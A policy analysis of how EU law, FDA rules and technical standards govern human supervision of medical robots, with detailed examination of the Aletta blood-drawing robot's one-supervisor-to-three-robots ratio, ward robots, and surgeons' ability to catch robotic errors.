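Hospitals must also monitor the robot and keep any automatic logs they control for at least six months. They must suspend its use if they have reason to think it poses a risk even when staff follow the instructions. They must report serious incidents immediately, first to the maker. Before introducing the robot, they must tell the affected workers and their representatives.

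The article requires a hospital to tell its phlebotomists about a blood-drawing robot, but doesn't require it to tell patients. The article's duty to inform people that a high-risk system is helping to make decisions about them covers only the stand-alone uses in the Act's Annex III, such as screening job applicants. Medical robots are high-risk under a different provision. National consent rules may still require hospitals to tell patients, and most of the patients interviewed in Nashville wanted that kind of information.

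### Which robots, and from when

A medical robot is high-risk under the Act if an AI system is the device itself or one of its safety components, and if EU device law requires an independent body to assess the device before sale. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, most medical devices that use AI need this assessment, though some in Class I, the lowest risk class, may be exempt because their makers can certify them.

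These conditions don't depend on how much the robot does without a person. The Act defines an AI system partly by its ability to infer, from its inputs, how to produce an output. A da Vinci that only reproduces the surgeon's hand movements probably isn't one. A bone-milling robot might not be one either, if conventional software steers the cutter along a path that the surgeon has approved. In that case, Article 14 wouldn't apply even though the robot could remove bone by itself. Article 14 could still apply to a robot that the surgeon steers, if it uses AI to keep the instruments away from an artery.

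Article 14 may also not apply to robots that handle patients on the ward. Ordinary patient hoists are usually Class I devices in Europe. If an AI-controlled lifting robot were also put in Class I, its maker could certify it without an independent body, and Article 14 wouldn't apply, even though the robot could drop someone. Robots that carry linen or medicines are probably not medical devices. They would count as machinery, which the 2026 amendments exempted from direct application of the AI Act, according to the legal news site Mondaq.

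Those amendments, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026 and set two dates for the high-risk duties. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety legislation. Medical devices are in the second group, so Article 14 will apply to them from 2 August 2028, a year later than the original Act provided.

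Even then, many robots in use will be exempt. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, which reproduces the amended text, shows that the duties cover a system already on the market only if its design changes significantly after that date. Makers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not the design changes. It isn't clear whether a publicly owned hospital counts as a public authority. In countries where the state runs most hospitals, the answer could determine whether many existing robots must comply.

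### The reform of EU device law

Article 14 may no longer apply to medical devices by August 2028. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a reform of the EU's device regulations that would make device law the main framework for medical AI and leave the AI Act with only a limited role. During the negotiations on the Omnibus, the European Parliament had wanted something similar, but the governments in the Council preferred to keep both sets of rules in parallel, and they prevailed. MedTech Europe, the device makers' association, then called the Commission's proposed reform "the critical vehicle" for its remaining concerns.

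CPME (2026), which represents European doctors, wants lawmakers to delete the provision because it would make safeguards such as human oversight inapplicable to medical devices. The German Medical Association (2026) objects that device law has no "deployer", the AI Act's term for an organisation that uses a system, and so would have no equivalent of a hospital's duty to assign competent supervisors.

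The second objection seems stronger. Device law already requires makers to reduce the risk of errors in use and to state any special training that users need, so a reform could build on those rules to recreate much of Article 14 for makers. It would have far less to build on for hospitals, which decide who supervises the robot.

Parliament's health committee partly responded to this on 3 December 2026, when it adopted its position by 28 votes to 3, with 6 abstentions, according to Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale*. The committee wants to remove duplicate AI requirements and have the Commission propose rules tailored to medical devices. It also wants health institutions to have rules on documentation and human oversight for high-risk devices. TÜV-Verband, the German association of testing bodies, warned the same day that fewer independent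 assessments and exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients. Its members earn money from independent assessments, but if fewer devices needed one, fewer would also count as high-risk under the current AI Act.

The full Parliament was due to vote in its 14–17 December session, before negotiations with the Council of the European Union. The Council's June progress report, *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026), records that several governments support limiting how the AI Act applies to medical devices, while some want to expand the powers to set AI requirements within device law.

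The Omnibus also offers a narrower route to the same result by letting the Commission limit particular AI Act requirements where device law already imposes equivalent ones. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) lists the legal acts that the Commission must adopt to specify the systems and requirements concerned. So a company designing a surgical robot for sale in 2029 knows when Article 14 is due to apply, but not whether it will have to follow it or a replacement that has yet to be written.

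### The American route

US federal law has no counterpart to Article 14. The FDA influences supervision through the terms it sets for selling a device. The maker states an intended use, and the FDA judges whether the device is safe and effective for that use. The da Vinci's labelling, for example, specifies use by trained physicians in an operating room, for the kinds of procedure described in the instructions.

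Most surgical robots reach the market through 510(k) clearance, in which the maker shows that the robot is substantially equivalent to a device already on sale. For a new kind of device with low or moderate risk, the FDA can use De Novo classification. It then writes "special controls", such as tests, training or warnings, which later devices of the same type must also meet. The riskiest devices need premarket approval, and the FDA can attach conditions to it.

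These rules bind the manufacturer. If a company obtained clearance for a robot on the basis that one surgeon stands beside each machine, and then advertised it for one surgeon overseeing three, it would probably need a new authorisation, because the change could significantly affect safety. Selling the robot for that use without the new authorisation would be illegal, and the FDA could seize the machines or take the company to court.

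Practitioners have much more freedom in the clinic. Under the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, the FDA may not interfere with their authority to use a legally marketed device for any condition within a genuine practitioner-patient relationship. In February 2019, for example, the FDA warned that nobody had established the safety and effectiveness of surgical robots for mastectomy or breast cancer treatment, and that it had authorised none for these uses. It urged surgeons and patients to discuss the risks and alternatives, but didn't forbid surgeons to use robots they already had.

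Federal rules define a prescription device as one that is unsafe "except under the supervision of a practitioner licensed by law to direct" its use. Supervision here mainly means that a licensed professional has to order the device or direct its use. Sleep apnoea machines, which blow air through a mask, are prescription devices, yet people use them at home while asleep.

Congress did give the FDA a stronger power to restrict a device's sale, distribution or use by regulation if the device would not otherwise be reasonably safe and effective. The agency can, for example, limit a device to people with particular training or to certain facilities, but it has seldom issued such regulations. State licensing boards, hospitals' own rules on who may operate, Medicare's payment conditions and the threat of a lawsuit mostly govern what happens in the operating theatre.

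A European hospital that ignored an instruction such as "one supervisor for each robot" would therefore break the law if the AI Act covered the robot. An American hospital generally wouldn't, though it might have to justify this in court after an injury.

The FDA can still affect what happens in a clinic through the machine's design. The da Vinci has a sensor that detects whether the surgeon's head is at the viewer, and the instruments don't follow the hand controls if it isn't. A hospital can ignore an instruction in a manual far more easily than it can rebuild the robot to remove such a sensor. But like a hold-to-run switch, the sensor can't detect whether anyone is paying attention. A supervisor who walks around the operating table would also need a different check.

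### Stopping, alarms and awareness in the standards

Technical standards are more specific than either legal system. They are voluntary in principle, but makers usually follow them because regulators accept compliance as evidence of safety. IEC 80601-2-77, published in 2019, covers surgical robots, which it calls "robotically assisted surgical equipment". It adds to the general standard for medical electrical equipment, IEC 60601-1, which still applies wherever the surgical standard doesn't change it.

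Under the general standard, a maker can rely on an emergency stop only if the operator will be close enough, and will respond fast enough, to prevent harm. The stop must be within easy reach, work with a single action and create no further hazard. The machine must then stay stopped until somebody deliberately resets it. For movements that could trap a person, the standard also describes a hold-to-run control, which requires the operator to see the movement and be able to let go in time.

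Under the standards, makers must justify their assumptions about distance and reaction time. No figure in metres or seconds applies to every machine, which is sensible, since a two-second delay can be acceptable for a slow bed but not for scissors next to a duct. But a maker who assumes an alert surgeon with a hand near the button will find it easier to conclude that the design is safe than one who assumes a bored surgeon across the room.

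A companion standard, IEC 60601-1-8, ranks alarms by how serious the harm would be and how quickly it would develop. In its fastest category, harm develops before a person would usually have time to correct the problem. Such an alarm is still useful because somebody has to treat the patient, but a manufacturer can't rely on it to prevent the injury.

IEC/TR 60601-4-1, the technical report that divides autonomy into four functions, deals most directly with robots that act by themselves. It advises makers to consider the degree of autonomy when they analyse risks and design the controls. This includes considering the operator's "situation awareness", which is the ability to perceive what the machine is doing, understand it and anticipate what it will do next. A surgeon who takes over in the middle of a cut needs all of these immediately. But as a technical report, the document contains only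 guidance and sets no requirements for robots to meet.

### A proposed cap on clinical actions

Regulators in both systems judge products one at a time. In *ARC*, a preprint from Wybe Labs, Eide and Holt (2026) propose a general limit instead. The company drafted two of the three schemes that the proposal builds on, so it has an interest in their adoption.

Their main idea is that a robot's ability to do a task doesn't give it permission to do so. Each grant of permission would cover one robot, one class of task and one site. It would also have an autonomy level, from A0 (teleoperated) to A5 (open autonomy), limited by the most intimate contact involved. A robot that physically assists people, such as by lifting them, could go no higher than A2 (supervised task autonomy), and only with live supervision. A robot that performs clinical actions on the body could go no higher than A1 (assisted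 execution). The action would remain the clinician's, and the robot would be "at most an instrument under continuous supervision".

The FDA has already cleared robots that exceed this cap. The *ARC* levels closely resemble the usual scale, and Lee and colleagues' count of cleared robots includes several above level 1, such as the TSolution One and the AquaBeam. A surgeon may supervise these machines continuously, but they carry out the task by themselves, which seems to put them at A2 or higher. A blood-drawing robot would also exceed the cap.

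The cap would be easy to check, and it comes closer than current regulation to what many patients ask for, but the evidence for it is thin. Eide and Holt base the limits for physical assistance and clinical actions on a study of older people's perceptions of social robots, which provides little evidence on whether a machine should mill a thigh bone. They also cite tests in which leading AI models broke physical safety constraints at least 30% of the time, but those were general-purpose models from 2025, and FDA-cleared surgical robots don't depend on them.

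The proposal's scheme for granting permission, "Levels of Earned Autonomy", lets a robot earn a higher level through supervised work in nonclinical tasks, but not in clinical ones, however good its record. The same limit applies to a routine blood draw and the clipping of a bile duct, although the consequences of an error are very different.

The part about earning permission is more promising, because it would require evidence from the place where the robot works. For example, a robot that delivers meals in a care home would need at least 400 supervised hours, with no more than 0.25 interventions per 100 hours caused by the robot's behaviour. That allows one intervention in 400 hours, and a robot whose true rate was nearly five times the limit would still pass by chance about one time in twenty. Eide and Holt say these thresholds are proposals that have not been empirically validated. A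 low count is also poor evidence about the supervisor, who may have missed things.

Because a robot can change after approval, Eide and Holt would also allow less autonomy to robots that learn on site than to those whose software stays fixed. Researchers at King's College London similarly want new rules for systems that keep learning, with surgeons remaining "chief decision-makers", according to a 2026 Frontiers release, *AI-embodied surgical robots can revolutionize surgery*. The FDA can already approve a plan for certain future changes in advance. Even with such a plan, a supervisor's knowledge of the robot's limits may be out of date within months, so the supervisor would need to hear about each change that affects how the robot fails.

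### Ratio, distance, time and proof

The table compares how the texts deal with four things a hospital would need to know before putting anyone in charge of a robot. The first is the supervision ratio, the number of robots one person may oversee at once.

| | AI Act | FDA authorisation | IEC standards | Eide and Holt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervision ratio | No number; depends on the maker's instructions and the hospital | Possible in the terms for a particular device | No general number | No number |
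| Distance | No rule | Possible in the terms for a particular device | Close enough to stop harm | "Continuous" or "live" supervision, no distance |
| Reaction time | No rule | Possible in the terms or the maker's tests | Fast enough to stop harm | No rule |
| Proof that the supervisor is effective | "Effectively overseen", with no test specified | Tests with users before sale, where errors could cause serious harm | Usability testing by the maker | Counts of interventions, which mainly measure the robot |

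Setting the first three separately for each device is defensible. A single ratio for both ward deliveries and gallbladder surgery would make no sense, and the maker knows best how quickly its robot can hurt someone. But someone then has to write down the numbers for each device, and neither Article 14 nor the general American rules require anyone to state a ratio or a reaction time that an inspector could check.

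Proof that supervision works is the more serious omission, because without it a hospital could comply fully with Article 14 and still have a supervisor who wouldn't notice the robot's error. The technical standards that might define effective oversight under the AI Act were still unfinished when lawmakers agreed on the Omnibus, and this was one reason for the delay to 2028.

The closest thing to a test of human supervision is the FDA's human factors advice that makers have at least 15 representative users from each main user group try the device in realistic conditions before sale. A maker could stage a robot error in such a trial and see who stops it. Even if all 15 surgeons did, the true failure rate could be as high as 18%. Surgeons who know they are being tested also probably watch more closely than usual.

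## One person supervising several robots: blood drawing and ward care

On 19 August 2026, the FDA authorised the Aletta, a blood-drawing robot made by the Dutch company Vitestro, and allowed one phlebotomist to oversee up to three at once. The ratio matters commercially because a robot that needed its own phlebotomist would save very little staff time. Whether supervising three at once is safe depends on how often the robots need help and what happens to a patient who has to wait for it.

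### What the robot does and what people still do

Before a robotic blood draw, staff establish who the patient is and whether the robot is suitable for them. According to epocrates' *First autonomous blood draw robot authorized by FDA* (2026), the supervisor then loads a cartridge of labelled tubes in the intended order. The order matters because the tubes contain different additives, and traces carried from one tube into the next can spoil a result. When Albert (2025) described the robot, it could not yet check the order or confirm the patient's identity against the laboratory's computer system, so staff had to get both right.

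The patient sits down and lays an arm on the machine, and the patient or the supervisor presses a button. The robot uses near-infrared light to model the arm and choose where to start looking for a vein. It then moves an ultrasound probe over the skin while spraying the skin with alcohol. Luuk Giesen, Vitestro's chief medical officer, explains in the ADLM podcast *Performance, safety, and patient experience of an autonomous robotic phlebotomy device* (2026) that near-infrared light alone would miss deep veins, whereas ultrasound shows a vein's depth, diameter and direction. The robot uses Doppler ultrasound, which detects the direction of blood flow, to distinguish veins from arteries. If no vein meets the criteria, the robot doesn't insert the needle and the patient goes to a phlebotomist.

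If a vein is suitable, the robot tightens a tourniquet, inserts the needle, fills the tubes one after another, turns each one over to mix it, retracts the needle and applies a bandage. This takes about two and a half minutes. The supervisor checks that the tubes are full enough, and a trained person cleans the machine before the next patient. Vitestro told Mesko (2026), in *What Really Happens When a Robot Draws Your Blood*, that staff occasionally add extra pressure to the puncture, as they do after a draw by hand.

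A blood draw can stop early in several ways. The patient can pause or cancel it before the needle goes in, and once it is in, either the patient or the supervisor can press an emergency button. Sensors can pause the machine and alert the supervisor. If the patient moves too much, the needle detaches automatically and the draw stops. The FDA's announcement doesn't specify whether a detached needle comes out of the arm or only comes free of the machine. If it stays in the arm, somebody has to walk over and take it out.

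So once the draw has begun, the supervisor is on the loop.

### The terms of the authorisation

The authorisation covers adults in outpatient settings, with a supervisor trained in phlebotomy who "remains available" throughout. European approval goes down to age 16, according to Deseret News (2026). The FDA's announcement doesn't specify a maximum distance or response time, or require the supervisor to keep all three patients in view. A phlebotomist at a desk between the machines is clearly available, but one drawing blood by hand behind a curtain might also count.

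The requirement for phlebotomy training is stricter than it had to be. Mayo Clinic's *Vitestro Human Factors Testing* describes a test with 15 supervisors who had phlebotomy certificates and 15 who had a high school diploma and no phlebotomy experience. Both groups received training in supervising the robot. Vitestro seems at least to have considered supervisors who couldn't draw blood. Such people would be easier to find and cheaper to hire, but they couldn't help when the robot failed to find a vein. Mayo lists no publications from the test, so there is no public comparison of the two groups.

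The Aletta was the first device of its kind, so the FDA used De Novo classification. The FDA's product database, *TPLC*, lists the new type as a "robotic peripheral venous blood collection system" in Class II, the middle risk class, under regulation 880.6975. The definition covers "automated or autonomous" devices that help find a vein, aim the needle or insert it, so a simple needle guide and a machine like the Aletta could fall under the same rule.

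The special controls cover labelling, performance testing and clinical testing, and similar robots that meet them can use the easier 510(k) route, as MedTech Dive notes. The FDA's announcement doesn't give the detailed requirements or make clear whether the limit of three is a special control or only a term of the Aletta's authorisation. If it applies only to the Aletta, a competitor with good data could ask for four or five.

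### What the trial measured

The published evidence comes mainly from ADOPT, the 2025 Dutch trial, funded by Vitestro, in which patients also rated the robot. The robot screened 1,743 patients and found no suitable vein in 110. Among the other 1,633, it drew blood with the first needle insertion in 94.5% of cases, which is 88.5% of everyone screened. The remaining 200 or so people, about one in nine, still needed a second attempt or a human.

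The 94.5% falls within the 93% to 97% that epocrates gives for trained American phlebotomists. But ADOPT had no comparison group, and the robot attempted only the arms it judged suitable. This selection probably matters most for people who described their veins as difficult. The robot succeeded at the first attempt in 92.7% of them, against a usual 75% to 85% by hand, but a phlebotomist can't exclude people whose veins don't show up on ultrasound. The robot may well be better at difficult veins. A trial that randomly assigned such patients to the robot or a phlebotomist, and counted all of them, would show whether it is.

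Some earlier figures were better. Albert reported conference data with 99% first-stick success in the difficult group and haemolysis (the bursting of red blood cells, which can make a sample useless) in under 0.1% of samples. In the published trial, haemolysis affected 0.3% of samples, which epocrates still describes as below typical laboratory rates. Overall success barely changed. Deswal (2024), in *Vitestro’s robotic blood drawing device meets trial endpoints*, had already reported 95% for an earlier phase.

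The trial's entry rules excluded many people who have blood drawn often. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Autonomous Blood Drawing Optimization and Performance Testing (ADOPT)* excludes pregnant and breastfeeding women, people unable to follow instructions, and people who cannot physically use the device. Staff also had to avoid any arm that was paralysed by a stroke, was on the side of a mastectomy, or had a dialysis fistula (a surgically joined vessel), a tattoo, extensive scarring, swelling, infection or a bruise at the elbow. A patient with one good arm could still take part. In a department with robots, phlebotomists would see a larger share of the difficult patients and fewer of the easy ones on whom beginners learn.

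Adverse events occurred in 0.6% of draws, or about ten patients. All were mild, including fainting-type reactions and small bruises, according to The Pathologist's *Robotic Phlebotomy Rivals Human Care* (2026). The trial was too small to provide much information about injuries rarer than about 1 in 540 draws.

ADOPT also provides little evidence on the ratio of robots to supervisors. Clinical Trials Finder's *Autonomous Blood Drawing Optimization and Performance Testing* shows that a supervisor and an operator at first carried out several steps by hand, and that only limited manual steps remained by the later phases. Neither Giesen nor epocrates reports how many robots each person supervised. Mayo Clinic laboratory director Brooke Katzman told Albert that her study would probably use one supervisor per robot, because staff had to obtain consent from each patient. If most of the trial patients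 had a supervisor close by, that partly explains why the adverse events were mild, and they might not be as mild if one phlebotomist supervised three machines.

The FDA also had data that are still unpublished. Its announcement describes success as "comparable to or better than" that of phlebotomists, but Patient Care Online (2026) points out that readers can't assess the size of any difference from the announcement alone.

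### Other robots that draw blood

A group at Rutgers University in New Jersey tested a much smaller machine, which uses ultrasound to guide a needle into a forearm vein. *First-in-human evaluation of a hand-held automated venipuncture device* (Leipheimer, Balter and colleagues, 2019) reports an overall success rate of 87% in 31 people. A later survey of nursing robots, *Advancing healthcare through mobile collaboration*, gives 87% as the rate for difficult veins and 97% for the rest, which appears to be a misreading. If 87% is the rate for everybody and 97% the rate for people with ordinary veins, the device must have done considerably worse than 87% on the difficult ones.

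Chinese hospitals have used larger robots for longer. According to the review *Intelligent blood collection robot*, a hospital in Shanghai put one into service in September 2021. *Clinical application of a fully automated blood collection robot* reports that 6,255 patients there were willing to try it over the following year. Staff ruled out 164 because of tattoos or scars, 75 changed their minds, and the robot rejected 50. It punctured the remaining 5,966 patients and succeeded with 94.3% of them.

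That is almost the same rate as the Aletta's, even though the Shanghai robot turned away under 1% of the patients who sat down at it and the Aletta turned away 6%. The Shanghai robot uses visible and near-infrared light without ultrasound, so one might have expected it to do worse. However, the two groups of patients may have differed a great deal, and the study lists the robot's manufacturer among its authors' affiliations.

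In April 2025, a hospital in Zoucheng, eastern China, ran a smaller test of the MNS R600, which appears to come from the same manufacturer. The robot succeeded at the first attempt in 60 of 63 healthy volunteers. Nurses succeeded at the first attempt every time, but they drew blood only from people on whom the robot had already succeeded. The median draw took 135 seconds by robot and 65 by hand. The gap was wider in Shanghai, where filling four tubes took 205 seconds by robot and 52 by hand, and 29 volunteers there said they did not want the robot again because it was slow.

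A nurse draws blood faster than any of these robots, so a robot saves staff time only if the person supervising it is also doing other work.

### When two patients need help at once

Suppose each of three robots needs the supervisor for a fraction *f* of the time, independently of the others. The chance that a particular pair needs her while the third robot does not is *f*²(1 − *f*), and there are three such pairs. The chance that all three need her at once is *f*³. The chance that two or more need her at the same moment is therefore 3*f*²(1 − *f*) + *f*³.

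That is the overlap from the supervisor's point of view. For a patient who has just started to feel faint, the relevant probability is that at least one of the other two robots already has the supervisor's attention. This is 1 − (1 − *f*)², which is much larger. The table is an illustration, since nobody has published a measured value of *f* for the Aletta.

| Share of time each robot needs help | Two or more of three need help at once | Minutes of this in an eight-hour day | Chance that another robot needs help when one patient calls |
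|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.7% | 3.5 | 10% |
| 10% | 2.8% | 13 | 19% |
| 20% | 10.4% | 50 | 36% |

The value of *f* depends mostly on routine work. If each patient occupies a robot for six minutes, including sitting down and cleaning, three robots handle 30 patients an hour and the supervisor has two minutes per patient. If loading, checking and wiping down take one of those minutes, each robot requires her attention a sixth of the time even if nothing goes wrong, and two or more require it at once about 7% of the time. Most of these jobs can wait, but she has to notice when something more urgent comes up.

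Patients whom the robot turns away or misses take up more of the supervisor's time. At ADOPT's rates, about 3.5 of every 30 patients would need further help. If the supervisor draws their blood herself and each takes five minutes, she spends 17 minutes of every hour on them instead of watching the robots. A second phlebotomist nearby would solve this, and big outpatient departments will usually have one. Giesen told Bristow (2025), in *The Robot Will Now Take Your Blood*, that Vitestro is focusing first on sites with at least 100 patients a day, but the company hopes to move to quieter ones later. A small clinic might have only one member of staff who can draw blood.

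The assumption of independence is also too optimistic. Patients who have fasted overnight tend to arrive together when the department opens, so all three robots will be loading at the same time. A faulty batch of cartridges or a network failure would affect all three. One patient who cries out may frighten the next. The supervisor starts each session, so she can limit the overlap by leaving a robot idle while she is busy, but this doesn't help a patient who already has a needle in their arm.

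Supervising three robots instead of one also creates a risk of mixing up patients' tubes. The supervisor may have three cartridges of labelled tubes in use at once, and if she swaps two of them, each of those robots will draw blood correctly into tubes with another patient's name on them. The patients would feel nothing wrong, and a doctor might later treat one of them based on the other's results. A scanner that matched the patient's wristband or appointment slip to the cartridge would do more to prevent this than a more attentive supervisor would.

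### Fainting, nerve pain and panic

Giesen compares the arrangement with self-service tills in a supermarket, where one employee looks after several shoppers. He describes a supervisor who reassures patients, helps them with the machine and monitors them. MedTech Dive describes a narrower job of checking the tubes and responding to alerts. A supervisor who waits for alerts depends on the robot to detect an emergency.

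Fainting is the most common problem. Vitestro told Mesko that it happens about as often as with manual draws, that supervisors can intervene immediately, and that special chairs reduce the risk of a fall. The movement sensor will probably detect a patient who slumps and drags the arm away, but it might miss one who goes pale and quiet with the arm still in place. People can also faint when they stand up after the draw, when the robot's sensors can no longer detect it. At the hypothetical pace of 30 patients an hour and ADOPT's rate of adverse events, a supervisor with three robots would deal with one or two such reactions in an eight-hour day. She can't safely leave a patient who has fainted, so the other two robots would be unsupervised for several minutes.

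Nerve pain is much rarer, but there is less time to react. A needle that touches a nerve can cause a sudden shooting or electric pain, and the right response is to take the needle out at once. A phlebotomist who hears the patient gasp knows to do this. A patient alone with a robot may think the pain is normal and sit still to avoid spoiling the draw. The emergency button helps only if staff have told the patient beforehand to press it for this kind of pain, and if the patient can press it with the free hand, which someone weakened on one side by a stroke might not be able to do.

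The machine's protections are better at preventing injury than at calming a patient who panics. The needle detaches if the arm jerks, but the patient may still be frightened, bleeding a little, and unwilling to try again, so somebody has to sit with them. Vitestro's founder, Toon Overbeeke, told Bristow that a supervisor will always be available but that the company wants experienced patients to use the robot unaided. That seems reasonable for someone on their tenth robotic draw who has never fainted. A department could seat first-time users and people with a history of fainting next to the supervisor, and start only one of their draws at a time.

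### What happened when anaesthetists covered more rooms

Nobody seems to have compared outcomes for blood-drawing robots when one person supervises different numbers of them. The nearest evidence comes from American operating theatres, where one anaesthesiologist often directs several anaesthetics at once. Medicare's rules allow up to four.

Burns, Saager and colleagues (2022), in *Association of Anesthesiologist Staffing Ratio With Surgical Patient Morbidity and Mortality*, analysed more than 570,000 major operations at 23 American hospitals. After adjustment for risk, 5.06% of patients died or had a serious complication when the anaesthesiologist covered an average of between one and two operations at once. The figure was 5.25% with two to three operations and 5.75% with three to four. The difference between the first and last figures is about one extra death or serious complication for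 every 145 patients.

The hospitals didn't assign ratios at random, so something else about busy days could explain part of the increase. But schedulers would tend to give the sickest patients more attention, which should have made the high ratios look safer than they are.

Epstein and Dexter (2012), in *Influence of Supervision Ratios by Anesthesiologists on First-case Starts and Critical Portions of Anesthetics*, used a year of records from one hospital to work out how often an anaesthesiologist would have had to be in two places at once for the critical parts of different cases. This would have happened to at least one anaesthesiologist on 35% of days if each supervised two rooms, and on 99% of days if each supervised three. Most of the conflicts came at the start of the morning, when all the rooms were due to start together. A blood-drawing department with a queue at opening time has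 the same problem.

A blood draw is far less dangerous than an anaesthetic, and the patient is awake and can shout. But when an anaesthesiologist is out of the room, a qualified colleague is still beside the patient, whereas a patient whose phlebotomist is away has only the robot. One person supervising three robots may well be safe for blood drawing, but the anaesthesia studies give no reason to assume so. They also suggest that the harm from having a supervisor cover several patients at once can be too small to notice without hundreds of thousands of cases.

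### The savings that justify the robot

Hospitals want these machines mainly because they are short of staff. Northwestern Medicine (2025) said its collaboration with Vitestro would help it address shortages and handle more patients. Gregory Retzinger, who runs pathology services at its main hospital, told Albert that "the biggest thing for us is we need personnel". Closer supervision takes up the staff time that the robot is supposed to save.

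A second illustration again assumes that each patient occupies a robot for six minutes, that drawing blood by hand takes five minutes of staff time, and that a colleague draws blood by hand from the 11.5% of patients the robot can't serve. The last column assumes that each robot needs help 10% of the time.

| Robots per supervisor | Staff minutes per patient | Time when two or more robots need help |
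|---|---|---|
| None (all by hand) | 5.0 | – |
| 1 | 6.6 | – |
| 2 | 3.6 | 1.0% |
| 3 | 2.6 | 2.8% |
| 4 | 2.1 | 5.2% |

With one supervisor per robot, the hospital would use more staff time than it does now. Most of the saving comes from adding the second robot. The third saves another minute per patient and the fourth only half a minute, but the fourth also roughly doubles the time when more than one robot needs the supervisor. Under these assumptions, two or three robots per supervisor looks like a sensible compromise, and the case for more is weak. Faster robots or fewer rejected patients would change the figures.

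Some of the people who will influence the ratio have money at stake. According to MedTech Dive, the investors in Vitestro's $70 million funding round in March 2026 included Mayo Clinic, which is running American studies of the robot, and the investment arm of Labcorp, a laboratory company that employs phlebotomists. Katzman is also an author of the ADOPT paper. None of this makes the results wrong, but it is a reason to want a study of ratios by somebody who won't profit from a high one.

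The conflict is milder when no phlebotomist is available. On the winter day that prompted Retzinger to look for a robot, staff had called off work and patients couldn't get their blood drawn. A robot whose supervisor's attention was slightly stretched might have been better for those patients than going home without a test. But managers who had left posts unfilled because they had robots could make the same argument on any ordinary day.

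### Robots that deliver, lift and monitor

On hospital wards, how many robots one person can supervise depends on what the robots do. If a pharmacist oversees a dozen delivery robots and each needs help 2% of the time, two or more will need it at once about 2.3% of the time, which is less than for three blood-drawing robots that each need help 10% of the time. When a delivery robot has to wait for help, the usual result is a late trolley, so one person can reasonably supervise many of them from another floor or another city.

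Aethon, the American maker of the TUG robots that carry medicines, meals and linen through hospitals, already has its own staff monitor them remotely and sort out robots that get stuck. The ward's nurses then don't really supervise the robots. Remote control also creates a security risk. In 2022 the security company Cynerio reported five flaws in the robots' software that could have let an attacker take control of them, and Aethon then fixed the flaws. A hospital that relies on a remote supervisor also needs somebody on site who can switch a robot off and move it if it blocks a fire door.

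Lifting is at the other extreme, with each robot needing its own supervisor at the bedside. She has to check the sling and the patient before the robot takes any weight, and she can have no other duties during the lift. Many hospitals want two people present when staff use an ordinary hoist. A lifting robot could save labour by replacing one of them, but the remaining nurse would have to steady the patient, watch the machine and reach the stop button by herself. Replacing both would mean relying on the patient to notice a badly fitted strap, and many patients who need lifting are too confused, too sedated or in too much pain to do so.

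A robot that monitors patients reverses the arrangement, because it watches people and a nurse responds when it raises an alarm. The number of false alarms limits how many robots one nurse can supervise. On a hypothetical ward of 30 patients, one false alarm per patient in a ten-hour night means an alarm every 20 minutes. At five minutes each, checking them takes two and a half hours of nursing time. Nurses who repeatedly answer alarms and find nothing wrong will start to answer them more slowly.

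### What happens at night

A ratio of robots to supervisors that works during the day can fail at night, when fewer nurses are on the ward, porters and technicians may have gone home, and patients are more likely to be disoriented. Robots, which don't get tired, also look most attractive at night.

In 2021, Japan's government lowered the minimum number of night staff for certain nursing homes if they installed monitoring sensors at every bed, gave staff communication equipment and met other conditions. A home that had needed two people on duty at night could then average 1.6. Unlike robots, the sensors can only alert the remaining carer that a resident is getting out of bed. The carer still has to get there, and may have further to walk with fewer colleagues on duty.

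Delivery robots are the easiest to run at night, because the corridors are empty and a remote operator can work any shift. A robot can bring a drug to the ward, but a nurse has to take it out of the locked drawer and give it to the right patient. If both night nurses are busy with someone who has collapsed, the drug stays in the drawer until one of them is free. A hospital can plan for this by having a person deliver urgent drugs.

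Lifting at night is much harder. Suppose a woman with a broken hip needs the toilet, and the only nurse on her side of the ward is with another patient. The hospital could lock the lifting robot so that it works only when a nurse holds her badge against it. That would prevent unsupervised lifts, but the woman would have to wait, and some patients who wait too long try to get up alone and fall. A comparison of supervised and unsupervised lifts would leave those falls out. To know whether the lock makes the ward safer, the hospital would have to count falls among patients waiting for help as well as injuries from the robot.

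## Whether a surgeon can catch a robot's mistake in time

A surgeon who oversees one robot and one patient can still fail to prevent an injury. She may look straight at the duct under the scissors without recognising it, recognise it but hesitate, or stop the robot at once but struggle to control the bleeding. Nobody appears to have published a trial in which a robot makes realistic mistakes on soft tissue and surgeons have to catch them. The nearest evidence, from surgical videos, X-ray reading, colonoscopy and driving, suggests that people catch some errors and miss many, even when they know they should be looking.

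### The five steps of a rescue

To rescue a patient from a robot's error, the surgeon has to notice that something is wrong, understand what it is, decide to intervene, stop the robot, and repair the damage or finish the operation by hand. The chance of a rescue is the product of the chances of the steps:

P(rescue) = P(notice) × P(understand) × P(decide) × P(stop) × P(repair)

Each term is the chance of success at that step, given that the earlier steps succeeded. A surgeon with a 90% chance of success at each step rescues 59% of patients. To rescue 90% of them, she would need about 98% at each step. The overall rescue rate also can't exceed the success rate at any one step, so a surgeon who notices 30% of errors can rescue at most 30% of patients, however well she does the rest.

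If a rescue means that the patient escapes injury, this product is *c*, the share of injuries from the robot that a supervisor prevents. This share helps determine whether supervision makes the robot safer. To prevent half of the injuries, a supervisor needs a success rate of about 87% at each of the five steps.

The formula leaves out the chance to repair a mistake after it happens. A surgeon who doesn't stop a bad cut in time may notice the bleeding a minute later and repair the vessel in the same operation. That is much worse for the patient than preventing the cut, but much better than discovering the damage two days later.

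### Noticing an injury on the screen

The best recent measure of the first step comes from a study of surgeons watching other people operate. In *AI‐Assisted Recognition of Actual Ureteral and Pancreatic Injuries in Laparoscopic Colorectal Surgery*, Ryu, Kamada and colleagues (2026) showed 150 surgeons five two- to three-minute clips of real keyhole bowel operations. Two clips showed an injury to the ureter, the tube that carries urine from the kidney to the bladder. One showed an injury to the pancreas, and two showed no injury. Half of the surgeons saw the plain video, and half saw it with software colouring in the ureter or the pancreas.

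The surgeons knew that some clips contained harmful events. When they thought an injury had happened, they clicked and chose the organ from a list. They could also report an injury after the clip ended.

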